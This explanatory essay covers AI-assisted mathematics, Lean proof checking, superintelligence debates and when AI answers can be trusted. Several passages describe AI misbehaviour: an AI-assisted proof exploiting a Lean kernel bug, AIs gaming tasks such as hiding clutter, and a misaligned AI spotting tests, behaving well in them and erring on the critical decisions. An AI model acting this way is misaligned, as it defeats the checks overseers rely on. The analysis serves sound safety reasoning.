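Claude suggested using a chain of about √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. A longer chain gains more, but the loss from controlling its errors grows with the square of its length. The gain and loss balance at around √*X* links, which produces the square root in the bound on prime counting. Alpöge says that Claude supplied tens of steps as surprising as this one, and adds in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

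This account of the division of labour is his own, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily check it, because he has not published his prompts or said how much computing the work used. He has an interest in praising Claude, which helps his employer, which had gone public the day before, and in taking credit for choosing the approach. Still, a rough comparison with the August result suggests that the steering mattered. Claude found something new but did not solve the problem when a software engineer guided it in August, and it solved the same problem in the autumn with a number theorist steering. However, the later work could also draw on OpenAI's October result and may have used a better version of Claude.

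### Which Riemann claims are secure

The classical Riemann Hypothesis is the most secure result. Several independent programs checked Alpöge's code, and a day after his announcement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves exactly that hypothesis.

Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It extends the original hypothesis to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and so to primes in regular patterns, such as those ending in 7. Keating considers it vastly more important than the original. The community's certificate does not cover it, but the mathematicians Andrew Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein have separately checked code for it and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge does not yet claim a proof of a still broader version,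 the extended Riemann hypothesis, but expects to prove it with more time.

Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has apologised for the confusion over the length of the written proof. He said that the figure of 250,000 pages, which many reports repeat, was a joke. The 17 million lines of code are real, but he admits that they are "full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut them to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has written a 265-page explanation with help from three AI systems, though it was still incomplete in late November.

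*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that at the start of December, no journal had published a full human-readable account of the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. This is good reason to think mathematicians have not yet absorbed the proof, but little reason to doubt that it is correct.

Alpöge's announcement also prompted Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician using conventional methods, to release his own 940-page attempt, which he says has gaps and is far from ready.

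### Failures and disputed successes

The famous results are a biased sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they don't. A test with a fixed set of problems gives a better idea of the success rate. In FrontierMath Erdős, run by the research group Epoch AI, AI with a fixed budget solved 2 of 68 open problems, about 3%. That would have been astonishing a few years ago. The AI might have solved more with a larger budget or a newer model, since OpenAI and Anthropic reached their best results with unreleased models and, in OpenAI's case, millions of dollars of computing.

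AI did worse when asked to produce good research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. But the study tests whether an AI can judge which experiments are worth running and whether the results amount to anything. An AI can avoid those judgments in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valuable however clumsy it is, because mathematicians had already agreed on the question.

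In biology, the dispute is about what the AI discovered. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped find a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed something useful, but the case isn't evidence that an AI made the discovery by itself.

Medicine has more evidence, though the successes are smaller. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that protein. In a 71-patient trial that the company and its partners published in 2025, patients on the highest daily dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Each group had fewer than twenty patients, so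 the difference could easily shrink or disappear in a larger trial.

### Do people and AI do better together?

On average, people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone, even though the person can always accept the AI's answer or ignore it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. The shortfall against the better of the two was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

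When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than the people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people usually made the results worse. For example, suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 90 right, and a doctor overrules it on 20 of them. If the doctor corrects five errors but changes fifteen right answers to wrong ones, the pair gets 80 right. To improve on a very accurate AI, a person has to recognise its few mistakes, which can be harder than reading the scans.

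Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly when people had to choose between options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains, but they made up only about a tenth of the results. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the AI systems were far weaker than today's.

Later studies with language models fit the pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 1,300 members of the public to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios. Given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or failed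 to pick the right suggestion from several. These models are also old by now, but much of the trouble came from how people used them, which a better model won't necessarily fix.

AI and people can work well together when their roles are carefully designed. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk one, whereas normally two read every scan. With the AI's support, radiologists detected 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. The trial compared this team only with radiologists working alone, so it can't show whether the team did better than the AI would have by itself.

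Chess is the best-known example of a human-AI team that worked for a while. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, presumably because the computers cancelled his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They had a better method for deciding which program to trust in which position. As the programs improved, people had less to add, and a player who overrules a top program today will usually choose a worse move.

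If mathematics follows chess, the period in which an expert improves an AI system's results may be short. It could last longer in research, because mathematicians also decide which questions to ask, while chess has fixed rules and a fixed aim. Alpöge's knowledge seems to have helped Claude in 2026, but nobody has published a test in which the same model attempts the Riemann hypothesis with and without him.

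### How close is this to a superintelligence?

In 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes called the Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers". A week before Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested perhaps 2050. Experts have been poor judges of what AI cannot do in mathematics, which is a reason to be cautious about similar opinions in other fields. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP, "I don't think any human was about to find this."

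A superintelligence, though, would need comparable successes well beyond mathematics, where proofs are easy to check and failed attempts therefore do almost no harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. The study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests a limit to this argument, since the agents could test whether their code ran but not whether the research was any good. Kirgis and colleagues also used a weaker model than Alpöge did. If the next generation of agents satisfies the original authors, that limit will look much less important.

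It is not yet clear whether Claude invented anything. Some advances need a new concept before anyone can state the answer, as subtracting three from two needed negative numbers. Keating thought OpenAI's October proof mostly combined familiar ideas in a way that people had lacked the courage or mental capacity to try, but the Riemann proof seems to him to use completely different ingredients. Filippo Nuccio, another number theorist, says it contains basically all the number theory of the last fifty years, in every branch of the subject. If those ingredients turn out to be existing tools, Claude's main advantage was breadth, which let it escape the burden of knowledge that holds back human specialists. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

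## Why hand the hardest problems to a superintelligence?

AI systems have had most of their success in mathematics, but the case for building a superintelligence rests on what it might do for everything else. I. J. Good made the boldest version of that case in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

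If Good was right, people working directly on cancer or clean energy would solve those problems sooner by building the machine and asking it. But each improvement might be harder to find than the last, as has happened in computer chip design, and that would slow the explosion. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, notes that sceptics dispute several of the assumptions behind the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good's proviso also leaves out the hardest part, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a machine would be docile.

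### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a case that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The "powerful AI" he describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Millions of copies could run at once, controlling laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to do. This "country of geniuses in a datacenter" falls a little short of a superintelligence, but Amodei predicts that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

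He reasons that more than half of the progress in biology comes from a few very general discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as gene editing and better microscopes. He thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters, and that many came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

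This evidence is suggestive at best. The same people may keep succeeding because an early success brings them money and the best students. The delay over CRISPR is more persuasive, though hindsight makes any discovery look easier than it was. Amodei admits that everything he predicts "could very easily be wrong", and he runs a company that sells AI. He also thought that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. AI systems can now prove unsolved theorems, one of the abilities he listed, but they have not yet shown that they can run a research programme in biology.

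### What more intelligence would not speed up

Amodei's essay qualifies its headline forecast by listing several limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists need more accelerator results to choose between theories. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and the laws of physics can't be broken. People also hold back progress, for example through rules on clinical trials or unwillingness to change their habits.

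To see how much these limits could matter, suppose that a drug takes four years to find and eight to test. An AI that makes the search ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. To make the whole process ten times faster, it would also have to cut testing to less than ten months.

Amodei has two answers to this. He thinks most big discoveries don't depend on one another, so an AI could work on hundreds at the same time. A century's worth of drugs could then go through trials together, even if each trial took as long as it does now. He also expects AI to find ways round some of the limits, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that he is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that these bottlenecks are impossible to speed up. That is true, but we also can't be confident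 that they can be sped up, and the forecast of a tenfold speed-up requires overcoming most of them within a decade.

Institutions may be the slowest part of solving these problems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei himself compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that problems such as climate change and poverty persist partly because huge numbers of people would have to act against their short-term interests to solve them. An AI would need a plan that works, that everyone finds morally acceptable and that people can carry out in time, and there may be no such plan. The chapter therefore objects to proposals like that of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who wanted to commit fully to building data centres because he believed the world would miss its climate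 goals anyway. Doing so would certainly add emissions in exchange for a speculative solution.

Some of the chapter's other doubts are less convincing now. For example, it argues that skill with language gives no good reason to expect scientific creativity, which was easier to believe before language models began to settle open problems in mathematics. But the argument about coordination is as strong as it was, because getting better at proving theorems doesn't make governments keep their promises.

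### Problems that people may be unable to solve

Speed matters less if people would never find the answer. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that nature doesn't give humanity only "fair" challenges, and that some problems may be too hard for even the best scientists to solve, or to solve in time. The problem it discusses is AI alignment. However, it is part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares oppose building superintelligence soon and call for a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI.

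Clear examples of problems that people could never solve are hard to find. Fermat's Last Theorem defeated mathematicians for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so even a long run of failures doesn't show that people can never succeed. The claim that people would find an answer too late is easier to defend. A patient with two years to live gains nothing from a cure that researchers find thirty years from now, and if alignment takes longer to solve than superintelligence takes to build, the solution may come too late to be useful to anyone.

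If people can't solve a problem, they may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, unless they can check it by a method such as a formal proof or a trial. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that an AI able to solve problems people can't would have to set its own goals and look for its own information, and could then choose goals that are bad for people.

### The operation that might kill everyone

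About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might be able to save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much risk people should take to get that help sooner. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics had made. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the patient will soon die of the disease.

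The calculation counts only people alive now, not those who might be born later, so extinction is bad in it only because it kills the present population. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom had already observed in his 2014 book that this way of counting favours speed, because people alive today may die before the technology arrives.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

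(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a risk of 96%, the average person's expected remaining life rises from 40 years to 56. But that average combines a 4% chance of 1,400 years with a 96% chance that everybody dies at once.

Most people would refuse that bet, and Bostrom notes that few would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. In a later model, Bostrom discounts each year of life by 3% for every year it lies ahead, which lowers the break-even risk to about 44%.

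Slow clinical trials make little difference to Bostrom's calculation. If the treatments reached people ten years after the launch, and people kept dying at the old rate in the meantime, the break-even would still be about 96%. So the bottlenecks that threaten Amodei's forecast matter little here unless they prevent the cure for ageing altogether.

### How long to wait

In reality people could also launch later, after researchers had made the AI safer. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall each year and looks for the date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. The best waiting time is

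*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the yearly risk afterwards. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the best wait is about eight months, and people would launch with the risk still near 19%.

That answer depends on a questionable simplification. To get an average of 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom assumes everyone has the same 2.5% risk of dying each year. But only 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, less than 0.8%, because most people are young and will die decades from now. The best launch date depends on the death rate at the time. At 0.9%, roughly the rate people now alive will face in ten years, the same formula gives a wait of nearly ten years. The 97% figure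 doesn't change, since it uses only the average remaining life, but the case for hurrying becomes much weaker.

Bostrom then assumes that the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before an AI capable of superhuman work exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help them, so he assumes that the risk falls very quickly for a few months, fairly quickly for another year and slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": getting to that stage fast, then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

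Pausing at the end is sensible advice if safety work goes best then. But many of the recommended pauses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* last exactly 1.3 years, the point at which fast progress stops in the model. Bostrom chose that schedule because it seemed plausible, and nobody has measured it. A better version of the plan, which he also models, sets no launch date in advance. Developers would keep testing the AI, launch it if it passed and wait if it failed.

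### When future generations count

Counting people not yet born changes the answer more than anything else in the model. Extinction would then mean losing every life that might have followed, and a delay of decades would be small by comparison. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom (2026) is dismayed that Bostrom left out future generations, since Bostrom had done much to make them central to the debate. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives.

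If only humanity's long-term survival matters, his formula should use the yearly risk of human extinction from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic, instead of one person's yearly risk of death. Suppose this extinction risk is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end it. With the same 20% launch risk falling by a tenth every year, the best wait is now about 29 years, when the launch risk would be just under 1%.

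| What counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive, a more realistic death rate | 0.9% | 10 years | 7% |
| Humanity's survival, few other dangers | 0.1% | 29 years | 1% |
| Humanity's survival, many other dangers | 1% | 8 years | 9% |

The 0.1% is a guess, and the last row shows how much the result depends on it. If other dangers were ten times as great, waiting would be much less attractive. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Counting future people therefore means taking much more care before building a superintelligence, but it doesn't mean that nobody should ever build one.

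At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years of waiting. Some philosophers deny that the claims of merely possible people can outweigh the lives of actual people, and on that view only the first two rows are relevant. Bostrom told critics that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but said it might be part of a more complicated view.

### Now, never or later

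In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. He thinks it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but he expects any superintelligence built soon to kill everybody, including the sick and dying people it was supposed to save. Delay would then lose no lives that rushing could have saved, and it would give people time to do the job properly.

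This is a good reply to anyone who treats the 97% calculation as a reason to launch today, but it doesn't refute the later models, which allow people to wait. Part of the dispute is about what numbers to put into those models. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best choice is to wait 35 years if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, and never to launch if it stays at 99% because safety makes no progress.

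But even at a 95% risk and with no progress, launching at once is still the best choice under the same model, and Yudkowsky would surely refuse. So he also disagrees with Bostrom's model about whether people should maximise their average lifespan. Many readers will find the 95% result absurd, and it probably is, because a tiny chance of an enormously long life shouldn't outweigh the near-certain death of everyone.

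Yudkowsky also argues that the sick have better options. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without superintelligence, and AI systems that work only on medicine could help. He recommends preserving people's brains until doctors can revive them, but this is very speculative, since nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain. The other options are real but may be too slow for people who are already ill. If one of them greatly slowed ageing, a longer wait would also be better in Bostrom's models, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

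A heart patient decides for themselves and risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including healthy children's. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, since the old and the seriously ill have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait for a safer one. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent first. Bostrom has answered a similar complaint by pointing out that working out the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is fair, but then the surgery comparison can't justify a launch by itself, because it assumes the patient's consent.

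### Making people more capable

If the hardest problems need more intelligence than people have, another option is to make people smarter. *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes biologically enhancing some researchers until they are one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These researchers might notice their own mistakes far more reliably, and could then work out how to build a superintelligence safely. They would also start with roughly ordinary human feelings and motives, which nobody can assume of an AI.

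Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know whether this would work. It would certainly be slow. If it meant altering embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about 25 years to grow up and train, and around 1.5 billion people would die in that time at today's rate. The enhanced researchers also couldn't win a race against AI companies, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down development of the most advanced AI first.

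Enhancement has its own dangers. A small group of unusually clever people might seize power, and ordinary human motives would do little to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a carefully designed institution. Their plan therefore depends on good institutions as well as biology. Embryos also cannot consent to enhancement, and parents might feel forced to enhance their children to keep up with others.

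Better institutions could help without any change to human biology. Better tactics against smallpox and a well-designed treaty on the ozone layer didn't require smarter people. For problems such as measles, where people know what to do and don't do it, improving institutions looks like a better investment than more intelligence of any kind. People who make better joint decisions are also less likely to take a foolish gamble on superintelligence.

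Stronger institutions can do harm too. Bostrom warns that enforcing a worldwide halt to AI development might require a powerful system of control that could slide toward totalitarianism, and that a temporary halt might become permanent. A weakly enforced halt could push the work into secret or military projects. The slower route may well be safer than launching a superintelligence now, but it depends on governments cooperating about as well as they did to protect the ozone layer, even though AI is worth far more to them than CFCs were.

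### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators whatever its competitors did. Amodei also wrote in the essay that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves.

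With this call, Amodei retracts some of his earlier urgency. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, ended with the words "We have no time to lose", and Haggstrom took him to be insisting that pushing ahead was the only option. Amodei doesn't retract his forecast about biology. Its 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, so a later arrival would postpone the benefits without reducing them. The call also doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down alone, because evaluators can watch a company work without slowing it down.

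Amodei and Bostrom now seem to want the slowdown at different times. Bostrom would hurry until a capable system exists and then pause, whereas Amodei wants companies to pace themselves while building it. If AI is already helping to design its successors, though, those two points may be close together, and both men would then be asking for a slowdown soon.

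## When would trust in a superintelligence's answers be justified?

A slower pace would give people more time to test a superintelligence before they relied on it. How much that would help depends on what tests can show, which varies widely between problems.

### Hard to find, easy to check

The counterexample that Claude found to the Jacobian conjecture in July took far longer to find than to check. The conjecture holds that if a polynomial function moves the points of a space, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always move the points back. A single function that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture, because no function can send that place back to both points.

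Mathematicians had failed to find such a function in 87 years. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, the formula was short enough for a single post on X. To check it, a reader only has to calculate the determinant and see where two points end up. (The original two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.)

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain why some claims are much easier to settle than others. One example can settle a claim that something exists, such as "this theorem has a proof". But no number of passed tests can settle the claim that a program has no security flaw, because the next test might find one. Kang and Kim prove that a cleverer AI cannot overcome this limit in general. It will find more flaws, but a program may still have one when the AI finds none.

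Only a proof that covers every case can rule out flaws, and an AI can sometimes supply one. In *Lean*, a talk about the language he created, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes an AI that translated a compression program into Lean and then proved it correct for every possible input.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a description of an object, and a proof as a program that builds an object fitting the description. For example, "7 is odd" means there is a whole number *k* for which 7 = 2*k* + 1. A proof can supply *k* = 3. Lean works out 2 × 3 + 1, gets 7 and accepts the proof. If the proof supplied *k* = 4, Lean would get 9 and reject it. A long proof has a huge number of small steps, and each must follow from definitions, axioms or results that Lean has already accepted.

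A small core program called the kernel does this checking. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematical collaboration, calls it the smallest and most trusted part of Lean. Everything else, including an AI, can guess freely because the kernel checks the results.

### The four checks on the Riemann proof

The Lean community blog lists four checks behind its certificate for Alpöge's proof, one of which was that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write down something complicated that means something else, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Alpöge proved a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody wrote it to suit his proof.

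The code also had to compile, meaning Lean had to process all 175,187 files without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. Compiling alone isn't enough, because a user can skip a step with a command called "sorry" or add a false axiom. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He also tested whether it could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A subtly wrong version of the hypothesis would probably fail that test.

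The community then had to confirm that the code proves that exact statement. Lean lets someone redefine the whole numbers, so a statement can look like a famous theorem but mean something else. To rule this out, the community put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with what Alpöge's code proves.

Finally, several programs written in different languages checked the proof. One checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Con-leche is one of two checkers that come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run code, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

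### What still depends on people

The community had good reason to be so careful. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and that a week-old version of nanoda also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. His team had a fix an hour after the report. In September, Lean's developers fixed three more faults that an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's internal models, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

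Hindustan Times defends using several checkers on the grounds that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This protects well against accidents, but less well against an AI that searches for bugs, because the AI can look for a proof that exploits a different bug in each checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones for this reason.

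*Can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post about a wager, predicts that a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year. The Collatz proof did not meet that standard, because anyone who reviewed it could see that it cheated. A mistake of this kind is very unlikely in the Riemann proof, because so many checkers have accepted it, including two that have been proved sound.

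Even the strictest procedure in the manual assumes that people made no mistake in writing the trusted statement. Somebody who knows both Lean and number theory has to check that the definitions match what mathematicians mean. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short and famous statement. It would be much harder for a theory invented by an AI, with hundreds of new definitions.

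A Lean certificate also covers only the code, not an account of the proof in ordinary language. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) claim that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluids does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. If they are right, the formal theorem could still be true, but the Lean code would not verify the written proof. Similarly, Rubinstein's explanation of the Riemann proof could contain errors even though the code is correct.

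### A drug, a climate plan and a forecast

Kang and Kim argue that no such checker can exist for questions about the world, because the answers depend on facts that no axiom contains. People have to gather evidence instead, and how much they can gather depends on the problem.

A drug is the easiest case. If 3,000 patients take it and none suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it harms fewer than one patient in 1,000 in that way. But if ten million people take the drug, it could harm nearly 10,000 of them. A longer or larger trial would reduce the uncertainty but delay the cure.

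Suppose instead that a superintelligence recommends cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. There is only one Earth, so there can be no control group, and a small release would not show what a large one would do to the monsoon. Scientists can compare the AI's predictions with the effects of volcanic eruptions such as Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree in the early 1990s. But those effects faded within a few years, and the AI's plan might run for decades.

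People can check forecasts in bulk. If an AI gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen. However, neither outcome can show that a single forecast of a 70% chance of war by 2050 was wrong. If governments act on that forecast and there is no war, nobody will know whether they prevented one or the AI was mistaken.

Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only when somebody has a derivation of it, and they allow no degrees of assurance. That is the right standard for a theorem but too strict for everyday trust. People sensibly take drugs and board aircraft without proof that doing so is safe. They rely on past cases being a good guide to the next one, which is less certain for a superintelligence.

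### Why a good record might not carry over

In 2018, Michael Atiyah, who had won the two most prestigious prizes in mathematics, announced a five-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians took him seriously because of his record, though his earlier successes had mostly been in geometry. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes one who found the argument incorrect "or at best far from complete".

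An AI's record could be a worse guide than Atiyah's. Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming, where they can reward correct answers automatically. A model may therefore have had the least practice on the problems whose answers are hardest to check.

A superintelligence may also have learned to pass tests without doing what they were meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, most of them told by the researchers involved. Some are impressive discoveries. In others, the AI met the literal terms of a task but not its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for removing visible clutter might learn to hide things under the table. The cases were chosen because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is.

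An AI with aims that people would reject is a harder problem, because it would have a reason to behave well in tests. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence has such aims. If a bad system would give itself away in 1% of tests, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the chance to about 1 in 200,000. But if a bad system can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, the chance stays at 10%, because good and bad systems would both pass. More tests of the same kind would not help, so testers would have to make tests indistinguishable from real use or learn about the AI's aims in another way, such as by studying its internal workings.

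### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers think people worry too much about relying on answers they can't check. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that depending on other people's knowledge is normal, even among scientists. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that someone can rationally believe a result because other people have good evidence for it, even if they can't follow that evidence themselves. He later stressed that this requires trusting the experts' honesty as well as their skill.

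Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, discuss a similar view from the philosopher Jakob Ortmann, who thinks an AI's established reliability is enough to justify trusting its answers. Medicine offers good support for this view. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni accept these examples but reply that when scientists depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the answer, and others can question that person and hold them to account. Current AI systems stake no reputation on their answers, and nobody can sanction them as they would a colleague, though people can sanction the developers.

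Questioning experts is useful partly because it tests them once more. An AI can answer questions too, probably more patiently, but if its aims are bad, its explanations may be no more honest than its original answer. Sanctions are useful because they give experts a reason to be careful and honest in cases that nobody will check.

Ortmann seems right about cases where people have established an AI's reliability. But anaesthesia's record comes from millions of patients, and doctors could usually see within hours whether it had worked. A climate plan or a strategy for avoiding a war has no such record. People would want to rely instead on questioning and sanctions, which are weaker checks on an AI than on a person.

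### Right 99% of the time

Even an established success rate doesn't show how much harm the errors do. Suppose a superintelligence makes 1,000 medical decisions for a government and gets 99% of them right. For 990 of the decisions, an error would kill one person. For the other ten, such as whether to give everybody a new vaccine, an error would kill 10,000. The ten errors could therefore kill as few as 10 people or as many as 100,000, depending on which decisions were wrong.

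If the errors are independent and equally likely on every decision, there will be about ten. Fewer than one in 500 such batches would have more than 20. The average loss is about 1,010 lives, nearly all of it from the roughly 10% chance that at least one of the critical decisions goes wrong.

Now suppose the errors are shared. There is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw makes all 1,000 decisions wrong, and otherwise they are all correct. The average number of deaths is the same, but the record looks perfect 99 times out of 100, and the other time about 101,000 people die.

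In the last case, the AI makes exactly ten errors, all on the critical decisions. It is still right 99% of the time, but 100,000 people die.

| How the errors fall | Average deaths | Chance of at least 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,010 | Practically zero |
| All together or not at all | 1,010 | 1% |
| Only on the ten critical decisions | 100,000 | 100% |

The last case could arise innocently, since the biggest decisions are rare and may be unlike anything in the AI's training. It could also arise because an AI with other aims waited for the decisions that mattered most. An auditor who checked 100 of the 1,000 decisions at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten errors. The auditor would do better to start with the critical decisions, provided someone can tell what the right answers were.

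### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

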